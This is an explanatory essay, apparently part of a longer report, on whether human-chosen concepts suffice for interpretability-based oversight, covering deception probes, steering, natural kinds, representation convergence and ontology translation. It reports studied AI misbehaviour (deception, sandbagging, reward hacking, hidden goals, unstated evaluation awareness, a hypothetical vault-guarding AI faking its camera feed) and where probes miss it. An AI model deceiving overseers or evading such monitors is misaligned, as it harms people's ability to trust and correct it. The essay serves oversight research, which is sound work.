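# Whether human-chosen concepts are adequate for overseeing what AI models learn

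## What overseers look for inside a model, and with which tools

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. One of its uses is oversight. An overseer is a person or institution that checks what a model is doing and can act on the result, such as a developer deciding whether to release a model or a government institute testing one. Because two models may give the same answer for different reasons, some overseers also examine the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer.

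Overseers usually start with a list of things to look for, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), fear, or reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating at it). Such a list, with a name and a rule or set of examples for each category, is a concept vocabulary. Nothing guarantees that these human-chosen categories match the ones the model formed during training. How well a human-made vocabulary works for overseeing such a model is an open question in AI safety. Biologists and physicians faced a version of this question long before.

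### Training a detector for deception

An overseer who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users can't point to deception inside the model, but can collect labelled examples and train a detector on them. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a common method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They take about 200 simple statements of fact, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and insert each one twice, with identical wording, as the model's reply. One copy follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and the other follows an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They discard the last five tokens (word pieces) of the reply, so that the statement breaks off before it becomes true or false. Then they record what the model computes over the remaining tokens and train a classifier to identify which instruction preceded the statement.

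Overseers record a model's activations. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, often several thousand long, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across all the numbers. Much research assumes that models encode many concepts as directions, so that an activation's position along a direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), collects evidence for this assumption and counterexamples to it, and treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

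A linear probe is a simple classifier that searches for such a direction. For a yes-or-no concept it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ comes out near 1 on the deceptive examples and near 0 on the honest ones. With two numbers in place of thousands, let $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. The activation (1.5, 0.5) then gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and $p$ is about 0.82. The activation (0.5, 1) gives −1, and $p$ is about 0.27.

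A high score shows that the information is there to read. It doesn't show that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers intervene on the activation, most simply by steering:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a direction, often the probe's own weights or the difference between the average activations on two kinds of example, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If the model's outputs shift towards the concept, the direction has some causal influence on them. *Breaking Bad* (2026) applies this test to an internal state it labels "going badly", which it constructed without any examples of cheating, and reports that the state drives reward hacking.

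The usual measure of a deception probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Natarajan and colleagues found that the recipe's default probe averaged 0.689 across ten deception datasets with Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. On one dataset, where prompts pressured the model to contradict facts it has learned, the probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Yet probes trained on samples from each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of that improvement may come from probes learning the quirks of a dataset, but the activations clearly held more information about deception than the default probe extracted.

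*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports the same pattern in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets but only 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on the target datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95 on all three.

Newer probes do far better, partly because researchers changed the concept they look for. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) targets knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, instead of "deception", which usually involves intent. This definition made it possible to label 163,016 transcripts with an estimated error rate below 1%. The strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting AI agents as they pursued a hidden side task, compared with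 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. Probes for this narrower concept caught much of the misbehaviour that worried the researchers, but the concept excludes, by design, statements that are true and misleading.

### Concepts chosen in advance and concepts nobody listed

All of these probes start from a concept that somebody named, as do the reward-hacking detectors in Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). A second family of methods starts from the activations and looks for structure in them. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained without human labels to rewrite activations as sums of a few units from a large learned dictionary. Many of these units are hard to name. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports activation patterns that don't map cleanly onto human categories, and suggests that the units in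 well-known demonstrations may be unrepresentative.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that doesn't need a list of concepts. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model registered that it was being evaluated but did not say so. An auditor whose list included only deception and sycophancy would have had no probe for evaluation awareness.

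Barez and colleagues recommend using preset concepts when people know which ones matter, and discovering concepts in the model when unknown failures are the main worry, as they often are in safety work. Even then, someone has to choose words to label the units of a sparse autoencoder, and a label in English relies on the categories English already has.

Researchers don't agree on what to call a "feature", the term for what these methods find. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts four uses of the word: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, or a part of a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) offers a broader first definition, a correspondence between something inside the model and an outside condition that the model exploits in a task. In this sense, a feature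 is a property that a model represents, whether or not people have a word for it. Barez and colleagues use the term only for representations of concepts that humans can interpret. They allow that a model may have other concepts too, but their narrower usage makes those easy to overlook.

### Two overlapping sets

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) represents human and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets. H is what humans know or can represent, and M is what the machine knows or can represent. Most interpretability research studies the overlap, M∩H. H−M contains the concepts only humans have, and M−H contains those only the machine has.

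The clearest candidates for M−H come from board games. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that surprised commentators and that players still discuss. Schut and colleagues looked for M−H concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and free of irrelevant detail. They kept only candidates that they could teach to another AI system and that added something not present in human games. Four top grandmasters then studied example positions and got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, so people can learn at least some of M−H.

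Concepts outside the overlap cause two different problems for an overseer. If a concept on the list lies in H−M, training a probe for it will still produce a direction, because a fitting procedure always returns something, but that direction will follow whatever happened to correlate with the labels. A concept in M−H can shape the model's behaviour without appearing on the list.

Concepts that humans and models seem to share are harder to deal with, because the same word can cover different things for each. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even an apparently shared concept such as "sentiment" would differ on close inspection, which is one reason they propose coining new words. They assume this difference and don't try to prove it, but researchers using probes have since found some suggestive cases.

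In one test, Natarajan and colleagues told a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known of software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies scored it as honest. The researchers suggest that the default probe may respond to a departure from what the role calls for.

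The word "true" raises a similar problem. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, told models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models affirmed between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3–6% without the persona, and the readings of truth probes shifted along with the answers. An overseer would therefore be mistaken to treat those readings as a record of what the model holds true about the world. When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect shrank by no more than 13%, so most of it came through some other part of the model.

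The human word, the model's category and the direction that the probe learned can all differ from one another, so cases like these don't settle where the mismatch lies. A false alarm can occur even when the model's concept of deception is much like ours, if the probe failed to capture that concept.

### What makes a vocabulary adequate

Whether a vocabulary is adequate depends on how the overseer intends to use it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and it can be useful even if it responds to something merely correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, it supports claims like "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence.

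Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 13 models that they had trained to hide a belief, after checking in the models' written reasoning that they held it. The three detectors that read activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on ordinary prompted lies but only 0.50–0.65 on these models, where 0.5 is guessing. Cooney and colleagues judged the strong hope well out of reach for the methods of the time. Within months, Hollinsworth and colleagues had probes that worked well in the same setting. In one test, the probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. Since the signal was present, much of the earlier failure must have come from the probes and their training data.

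Overseers use categories for four purposes, each with different requirements. For detection, a proxy can be enough. Prediction requires a category that stays the same in new situations, which the role-playing probe of Yoo and Skapars did not supply. Intervention requires a category that the model's computation uses, and Ghosh's truth directions mostly failed that requirement while remaining readable. Assigning responsibility requires a category that fits a human norm. People ordinarily call a falsehood a "lie" only when it is told in order to deceive. Both Cooney and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues leave that intent out of their definitions, which is sensible for detection but less so for an inquiry into blame.

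For any of these purposes, one can put a vocabulary to four tests:

- Coverage: does it include everything that matters for the purpose?
- Grain: does it divide its subject finely enough, and no more finely than the purpose requires?
- Validity: does each label or detector track the property it is supposed to track?
- Expressibility: can people put the concepts into words that they can use with one another?

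An invented example shows how an overseer's vocabulary can pass some tests and fail others. A lender's AI assistant answers 1,000 questions about loan fees. In 60 replies it states a wrong fee, and in another 40 it states a correct fee but omits a second one the customer would want to know about. The other 900 replies are fine. The overseer's vocabulary has one entry, "false statement", and its detector flags 57 of the 60 wrong fees, 9 of the good replies and none of the omissions. Validity is high and everyone understands the label, but coverage is poor because 43 of the 100 misleading replies are not flagged. The overseer could widen the entry to "misleading reply" and retrain the detector. Coverage would then be complete, but the grain would be too coarse to guide repairs, because fixing wrong fees takes a corrected price table and fixing omissions takes a rule about disclosure.

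Real deception detectors raise the question of whether human concepts are too broad or too narrow. Natarajan and colleagues wrote training prompts for 16 kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across all ten datasets. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset, with hindsight, raised the average to 0.797, which supports finer divisions. But the scores of many specialised probes rose and fell together, and the 16 kinds grouped into four clusters, so this model seems to have fewer directions for deception than people have words for it.

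### Why compare species and diseases

Biologists and physicians also named categories before they could examine the underlying biology. People counted whales as fish and fevers as diseases in their own right, and had to revise these categories after learning more about anatomy, descent and infection. They had to decide when a category had left something out, when to merge or divide categories, and whether agreement on a label meant that the label was right. The effects of their decisions have had decades or centuries to appear, while the oldest deception probes are a few years old.

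Comparing language models with organisms and patients can mislead, because only the models were trained on human writing. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a language model's concepts are statistical clusters that reflect how words are distributed in its training text. If that is even roughly right, human categories are more likely to fit a language model than they were to fit organisms, and AlphaZero, which learned without human games, is a doubtful guide to how much of a language model lies outside our vocabulary. The same training also makes false matches more likely. A model that has learned from many texts about deception will represent deception as a topic, and a probe may detect the topic when nobody is deceiving anyone. The default probe of Natarajan and colleagues flagged many innocuous pieces of fiction. Unlike taxonomists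 and physicians, overseers can run the same model again with a single direction altered and see what changes.

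## Whether there is one right way to divide the world into kinds

An overseer who looks inside a model for deception or fear is betting that the model sorts the world into roughly the same categories as people do. A simple argument supports the bet:

1. The world has real divisions, which don't depend on who describes them.
2. Any sufficiently capable learner finds those divisions.
3. People have found them and have words for them.
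4. Therefore people's words will fit the features of a capable model.

The conclusion holds only for concepts that satisfy all three premises. An overseer could be right to rely on it for "dog" or "temperature" but wrong to do so for "sycophancy".

### Green, grue and the sense of similarity

Samples of sulphur share many properties, and chemists keep finding more, while white things share little besides their whiteness. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill used this contrast to separate real kinds from mere groupings, and philosophers now call the real ones natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes them as groupings that follow the structure of nature rather than people's interests or actions. Natural kinds support prediction. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of sulphur knows roughly what to expect of the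 next, but measuring the melting point of one white object is almost no help in predicting another's.

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past observations can't, by themselves, pick out the groupings that support prediction. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain date, say 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", yet the second statement implies that any emerald not examined before 2050 is blue.

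Goodman argued that grue cannot be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a date. He defined a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2050 and otherwise bleen", so their definition of green would mention a date.

Overseers face a practical version of this problem. The labelled examples used to train a deception probe usually fit several categories at once, such as "deceptive", "told to play a deceiver" and "out of keeping with the role", so the examples don't determine which of these the probe learns. The difference appears only in new situations, as it did with the Boeing spokesperson.

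The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that people prefer green to grue because they share a sense of which things resemble one another. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he calls this sense an animal endowment. He says it presumably came from natural selection, since it matches nature's regularities well enough for everyday predictions to succeed. The sense changes as a person matures, and science eventually replaces it with standards of similarity drawn from theory. Diamond looks more like glass than like graphite, for example, but chemists group it with graphite because both are carbon.

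Quine's reason for trusting human categories depends on a history that language models don't have. Their standards of similarity come from training and may resemble ours, but only evidence about the models can show that they do.

### Clusters, mechanisms and cross-cutting classifications

Many useful categories lack a single defining property like gold's atomic number. Richard Boyd proposed that such a category can still be a natural kind if its members share a cluster of properties and some mechanism makes those properties occur together. Philosophers call this a homeostatic property cluster. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* applies the idea to medicine. In type 1 diabetes, for instance, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, and this process produces the thirst, weight loss, high blood sugar and response to insulin injections. A doctor who sees some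 of these can predict the others.

Boyd (1991) defended this view against Ian Hacking, who had challenged philosophers' new enthusiasm for treating almost every category as a natural kind. The dispute matters for overseers because the words on their lists mostly describe social behaviour. On Boyd's account, deception would be a real kind in a model if some mechanism in that model made the signs of deception occur together, which researchers can test. The four clusters that Natarajan and colleagues found among their deception probes are weak evidence for a few mechanisms rather than one, since probes can give similar scores without sharing a cause.

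In a 1993 book, John Dupré went further, arguing that several classifications of the same things can cut across one another and be equally real, a view he called promiscuous realism. Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family with tulips, based on the plants' structure. Cooks also group onions and garlic together, but leave out tulips. Neither grouping is mistaken, since each reflects real properties of the plants and supports predictions that the other doesn't.

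Dupré's view can answer the worry that it admits every classification, including grue, by requiring a classification to support successful predictions or explanations for some purpose, which grue has never done. Barberousse, Longy and colleagues (2020) place Dupré among the philosophers who judge kinds by their explanatory or predictive power. If he is right, the world has many sets of real divisions, and a model and its overseer could use different sets that are both good.

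Each of these views fits some subjects better than others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses the chemical elements to illustrate the view that kinds have essences, biological species to illustrate property clusters, and psychiatric categories to illustrate promiscuous realism. The concepts overseers use, such as "deception", "fear" and "sycophancy", are much more like psychiatric categories than chemical elements, so the case for one right set of divisions is weakest for them.

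### Natural abstractions and a theorem about translation

Even where the world has clear divisions, learners might not find them. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, holds that they generally will. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes it as the claim that basic features of the world lead almost all cognitive architectures to converge on particular ontologies, which are the sets of things and properties that a person or machine uses to model the world.

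*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about when such agreement is certain. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain the link between the observations with different hidden variables, which are quantities the agents infer rather than observe. Alice wants to know whether her hidden variable can be recovered from Bob's, whatever his turns out to be.

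It will be if her variable, $\Lambda$, meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{(mediation)}$$

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0 \qquad \text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means that once Alice knows $\Lambda$, she can learn nothing more about one observation from the other. In the redundancy condition, $H$ stands for remaining uncertainty, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Redundancy means that Alice can work out $\Lambda$ from either observation alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

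Temperature is an example. In a container of gas that has reached equilibrium, measuring any small region gives the temperature of the whole, so temperature is redundant across regions. Given the temperature, knowing how molecules move in one region provides almost no further information about how they move in a distant region, so temperature also mediates between regions.

The proof works because Bob's hidden variable must account for everything that links $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice's variable can be worked out from either observation, so it is part of what links them, and Bob's variable must contain it. Alice can be sure of a translation only if her variable can be worked out from each observation, because Bob could use either one as his hidden variable. If both agents use natural latents, each can recover the other's exactly.

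Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and the guarantee then weakens by a known amount:

$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}} \mid \Lambda_{\text{Bob}}) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measures how far Bob's variable falls short of mediation, and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ measures how far Alice's falls short of redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Bob's variable is the bias, which mediates exactly. Alice's variable is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The same side nearly always comes up more often in the second batch, so knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable on average, mostly from coins that are close to fair. The bound is therefore about 0.12 bits, compared with the initial 1 bit of uncertainty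 about Alice's variable, so the translation is nearly perfect.

A small change to the numbers can make the guarantee useless. Suppose an overseer tracks two signs of deception, each present in half of all cases, and the signs agree 80% of the time. The signs share no fact that could be determined with certainty from either one alone, so no exact natural latent exists. If Alice uses the first sign as her variable, the second leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it. The formula gives a bound of 1.44 bits, which is more than the 1 bit of uncertainty there was to begin with, and even a tighter version of the bound for such cases gives 0.72. Bob could explain the same data perfectly well with a variable that reveals little about Alice's.

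Wentworth and Lorell accept that natural latents don't always exist. Even where one does, the theorem assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about the observations, an assumption that fails when a model predicts better than its overseer. The theorem also guarantees that some function translates one variable into the other, but that function might be far too complicated for a linear probe. Nor does it show that trained networks use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell only suggest that they might, because a system with limited room to store information benefits from keeping the smallest variable that links its observations.

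### Tests of whether neural networks converge

The best-known claim that networks do converge comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks trained on different data and for different goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper gave three reasons. Fewer representations work for a model that must do many tasks. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

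Their main test compared models trained only on images with models trained only on text. They took 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions, gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and asked whether the two models placed the same items close together. For each item $i$ they listed its $k = 10$ nearest neighbours in each model, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and averaged the overlap:

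$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

If the models share two of ten neighbours for every item, the score is 0.2. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher when compared with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that was strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with much left to explain.

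They also proved that certain idealised learners converge exactly if every way of observing an event preserves all the information about it. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) extends the theory to a family of training methods in practical use. These methods reach the same solution, up to a rotation, if images and text depict one world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. Real captions leave out most of what is in an image, which is one reason to expect partial agreement at best.

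*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later questioned these measurements, because larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to shared structure. Some measures rise when activations contain more numbers, even if the data are random. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the highest-scoring pair. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, recomputing the scores, and counting only agreement above what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between score and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of the overall pattern of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are near each other, but not on how near.

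In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of neighbours vision and language models agree on. With only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may simply be another vehicle, and both models can find it. With millions, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a car of the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the comparison set from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement was also stable when the neighbourhood grew with the set to always contain the nearest 1% of items. This evidence suggests that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped, but with little gain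 beyond 100 to 250 words.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, qualify both critiques. They argue that the studies reach different conclusions partly because some apply stricter criteria than others. Two models can have all the same neighbours for each item, for example, but different distances between items. They also found that correcting for the choice of the best layer can itself erase a trend. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, whereas comparisons at fixed layers kept the trend's direction. They regard convergence in overall structure as an open question. They attribute the drop that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to scale, because ten neighbours among millions cover a much smaller region than ten among a thousand. This explanation is compatible with the models differing in fine distinctions,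 but it makes the drop a poor measure of how much they differ overall.

Koepke and colleagues had also reported that recent language models no longer become more aligned with vision as they improve on reasoning tests. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) traced much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when the detailed captions were cut to a tenth of their length, so the improvement seems to have come from clean, informative text rather than length. The best pairs of vision and language models scored above 0.3 for alignment, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type. Skill at mathematics, however, had no significant link with alignment.

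The evidence supports a limited form of the claim that capable learners divide the world into the same kinds. Networks trained on different kinds of data share coarse structure, and models trained on the same kind of data share more. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from different families ordered images within a category almost identically from detailed captions, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. A category found in one language model therefore has a good chance of appearing in another. However, nearly all of these tests used pictures of ordinary things and their captions, so they provide little evidence about categories such as deceit or reward hacking.

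### Agreement between machines and agreement with people

Even if two models arrange their inputs alike, an overseer still doesn't know what the arrangement represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "dog or horse in bad light". Correlation can't settle which, and neither can finding a second system with the same pattern of responses. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state, which is also a reason for overseers to intervene on activations and not only read them.

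*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that models converge as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they converge to. Models might agree with one another on categories that no person uses.

Models might also agree with people for reasons unrelated to natural kinds. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often set out to build systems that reason like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Convergence with people should therefore be tested separately from convergence among models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) does this by examining whether the factors thought to make models converge also make them more similar to human brains. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that what vision and language models have in common reflects subtle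 distinctions that match human judgments.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of human and model categories. It uses classic psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people judged whether items belonged to a category and how typical they were (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). The combined set had 1,049 items in 34 categories. Shani and colleagues took the internal representations of these words from more than 40 language models and had an algorithm sort them into as many groups as people had used. They then scored how closely the algorithm's groups matched the human ones, from 0 for chance to 1 for identical grouping.

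Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the representation of a word on its own, and about 0.55 at the best layer once the model had processed the word in context. Shani and colleagues also tested typicality by measuring how close each item's representation was to that of its category's name and comparing the result with people's ratings. Most models of the type used for chatbots had correlations below 0.15, and the layers that sorted items into categories best tended to do worse on typicality. The models had recognisable categories of birds and furniture, but their representations mostly failed to place robins closer than penguins to "bird".

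This may understate how well the models capture typicality, because a model could encode it in some way other than closeness to the category's name, and a probe might find it. Shani and colleagues also report that the models' groupings balance compressing information against keeping similar items together more efficiently than human categories do. Some of that advantage comes from the method, because the sorting algorithm tries to minimize the spread within groups, and that spread is half of what the efficiency score measures. The finding that models match broad boundaries is better supported.

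Larger language models matched people little better than smaller ones. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 0.60, which equalled or beat the scores of models a hundred times larger. In the tests by Herbst and colleagues, however, more capable language models agreed more with vision models. The two studies measured different things, so this comparison is only suggestive, but growing agreement among models may not mean growing agreement with people.

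Models can also make distinctions that human annotators didn't. *Asking without Telling* (2020), an early study of this kind, extracted categories from the language models BERT and ELMo without specifying them in advance. Some matched familiar categories, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others were not among the standard labels, such as a division between large and small numbers. People understand that division, but a researcher who tested only for the standard labels would have missed it.

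### Whether people have found the right divisions

The remaining premise is that people already have words for the divisions that matter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* gives the realist argument for it, which is that concepts of natural kinds are central to human thought because they let people identify real groupings. The history of science supports the premise only in part. According to the philosopher Khalidi, scientists keep revising categories that fail to match real divisions until they do match. This is a reason to trust categories that have survived many revisions, but most of the words on an overseer's list have not been through this process as descriptions of AI models.

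*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes three kinds of concepts. Concepts of things people perceive, such as dogs and chairs, have changed little since ancient Greece, and a more advanced system may have no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts have changed enormously, and the essay predicts that an advanced system will keep replacing them, especially in physics and mathematics. Other concepts exist only because of some activity, as the concept of a pawn exists because of chess, and a system with its own activities would form concepts to suit them.

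Hewitt and colleagues use a related argument against what they call automatic convergence, the view that the gap between human and machine concepts will close on its own as models get larger. Supporters of this view point out that the overlap between the two has grown quickly as models have gone from barely writing a paragraph to writing poetry and code. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap could narrow only while machines were approaching human ability, and that machines that exceed it will probably widen the gap, since people don't yet know how to do what such machines do. They add that a meaningless change to one word of a prompt can drastically change a model's response, for reasons people still can't follow.

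Greater ability doesn't always require new concepts. A program can outperform people by applying familiar ideas faster or to more cases, and a strange reaction to a prompt may reflect a processing fault rather than an unfamiliar category. But AlphaZero's chess concepts show that superhuman skill sometimes does come with new categories. The prediction that convergence could stop or reverse is therefore plausible, but more so for some subjects than others.

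Supporters of human vocabularies have a different reply, which doesn't depend on natural kinds. Language models learn from human writing, so they may inherit human categories whether or not those categories match the world's divisions. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* mentions a strong form of this view, that learning a language means learning its ontology, and considers it partly correct. Shani and colleagues provide some evidence for it. They found that Word2Vec and GloVe, two simple methods from the early 2010s that represent words by the words that appear near them, matched human categories about as well as much newer models did. Almost any method seems able to recover the broad categories from the statistics of text.

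Inheritance explains why a model would have human categories, but it doesn't limit the model to them. It also doesn't favour true categories over false ones. A model that learns from old medical books will pick up discarded diseases along with real ones. Inheritance is strongest for words that people have long used in many contexts. "Lie" and "fear" are common in human writing, so for them inheritance is a better reason to expect a match than any convergence on natural kinds. It gives much less reason to expect a match for categories that a model forms through trial and error on tasks, where training rewards success and no human text supplies the words.

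## Translating between an overseer's model of the world and a machine's

An overseer whose categories differ from a model's may need only a translation, without learning the model's categories. A translation here is a rule that takes a situation as the model represents it and gives an answer in the overseer's words. Researchers first studied such rules as a way to preserve a machine's goals.

### Carrying a goal from one ontology to another

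Suppose a designer builds a machine that uses classical physics and gives it the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by how the room's atoms move. If the machine later switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer refers to anything. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The designer could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the machine's model of the world changes. De Blanc rejected that option because designers care about the world itself, and a machine could get good readings by tampering with its sensors.

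He proposed a map, $\phi$, from the machine's new states to its old ones. If $U$ gives the value of each old state, then $U \circ \phi$ gives each new state the value of the old state it corresponds to. When the match is uncertain, $\phi$ returns probabilities and the machine averages the values.

In de Blanc's example, a machine believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc had a program search for two maps between the old and new descriptions, one in each direction. Translating a cell, predicting a move and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting the move directly, and the two descriptions should agree about what the machine will see. The best map from new cells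 to old ones matched each end of the corridor with the same end, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth cell with the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly, with a probability of 0.503 for the old second cell and 0.496 for the old third.

The original goal gives the four old cells, from left to right, the values $U = (0, 0, 0, 1)$. Averaging these values, weighted by the map's probabilities, gives the five new cells the values $U \circ \phi = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, so the machine should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

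Other goals translate less well. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, $U \circ \phi$ would be (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), so standing in the middle cell would count as about half a success, although nobody chose that. Predictions about the middle cell are also inaccurate. A step to the right from there always leads to the fourth cell, but translating into the old corridor, taking the step and translating back gives the fourth cell a probability of only 0.36, and the fifth cell 0.50. The goal of reaching the right end translated well because both descriptions represent that place in the same way.

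*The Pointers Problem* describes a more general form of this difficulty. People mostly care about things they infer rather than observe, such as whether someone else is happy. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, those inferred things correspond to in the world or in another agent's model, and to define "correspond". The word "tree" refers to a pattern that a very different learner could also find, because examining one tree helps to predict others. But someone might want ghosts to be happy, and a machine with an accurate model of the world would have nothing in that model that corresponds to ghosts. If the machine used the person's model instead, it might make bad predictions.

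An overseer who asks whether a model is afraid faces the same problem, since fear is also something people infer. The word "fear" might refer to something in the model, as "tree" refers to something in a forest, or it might refer to nothing, like "ghost".

### The guarded diamond

People care about how things are, not only how they look. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, based a well-known thought experiment on this difference. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an AI system protects a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system chooses actions whose videos look good. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might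 replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture, and the video would still look fine.

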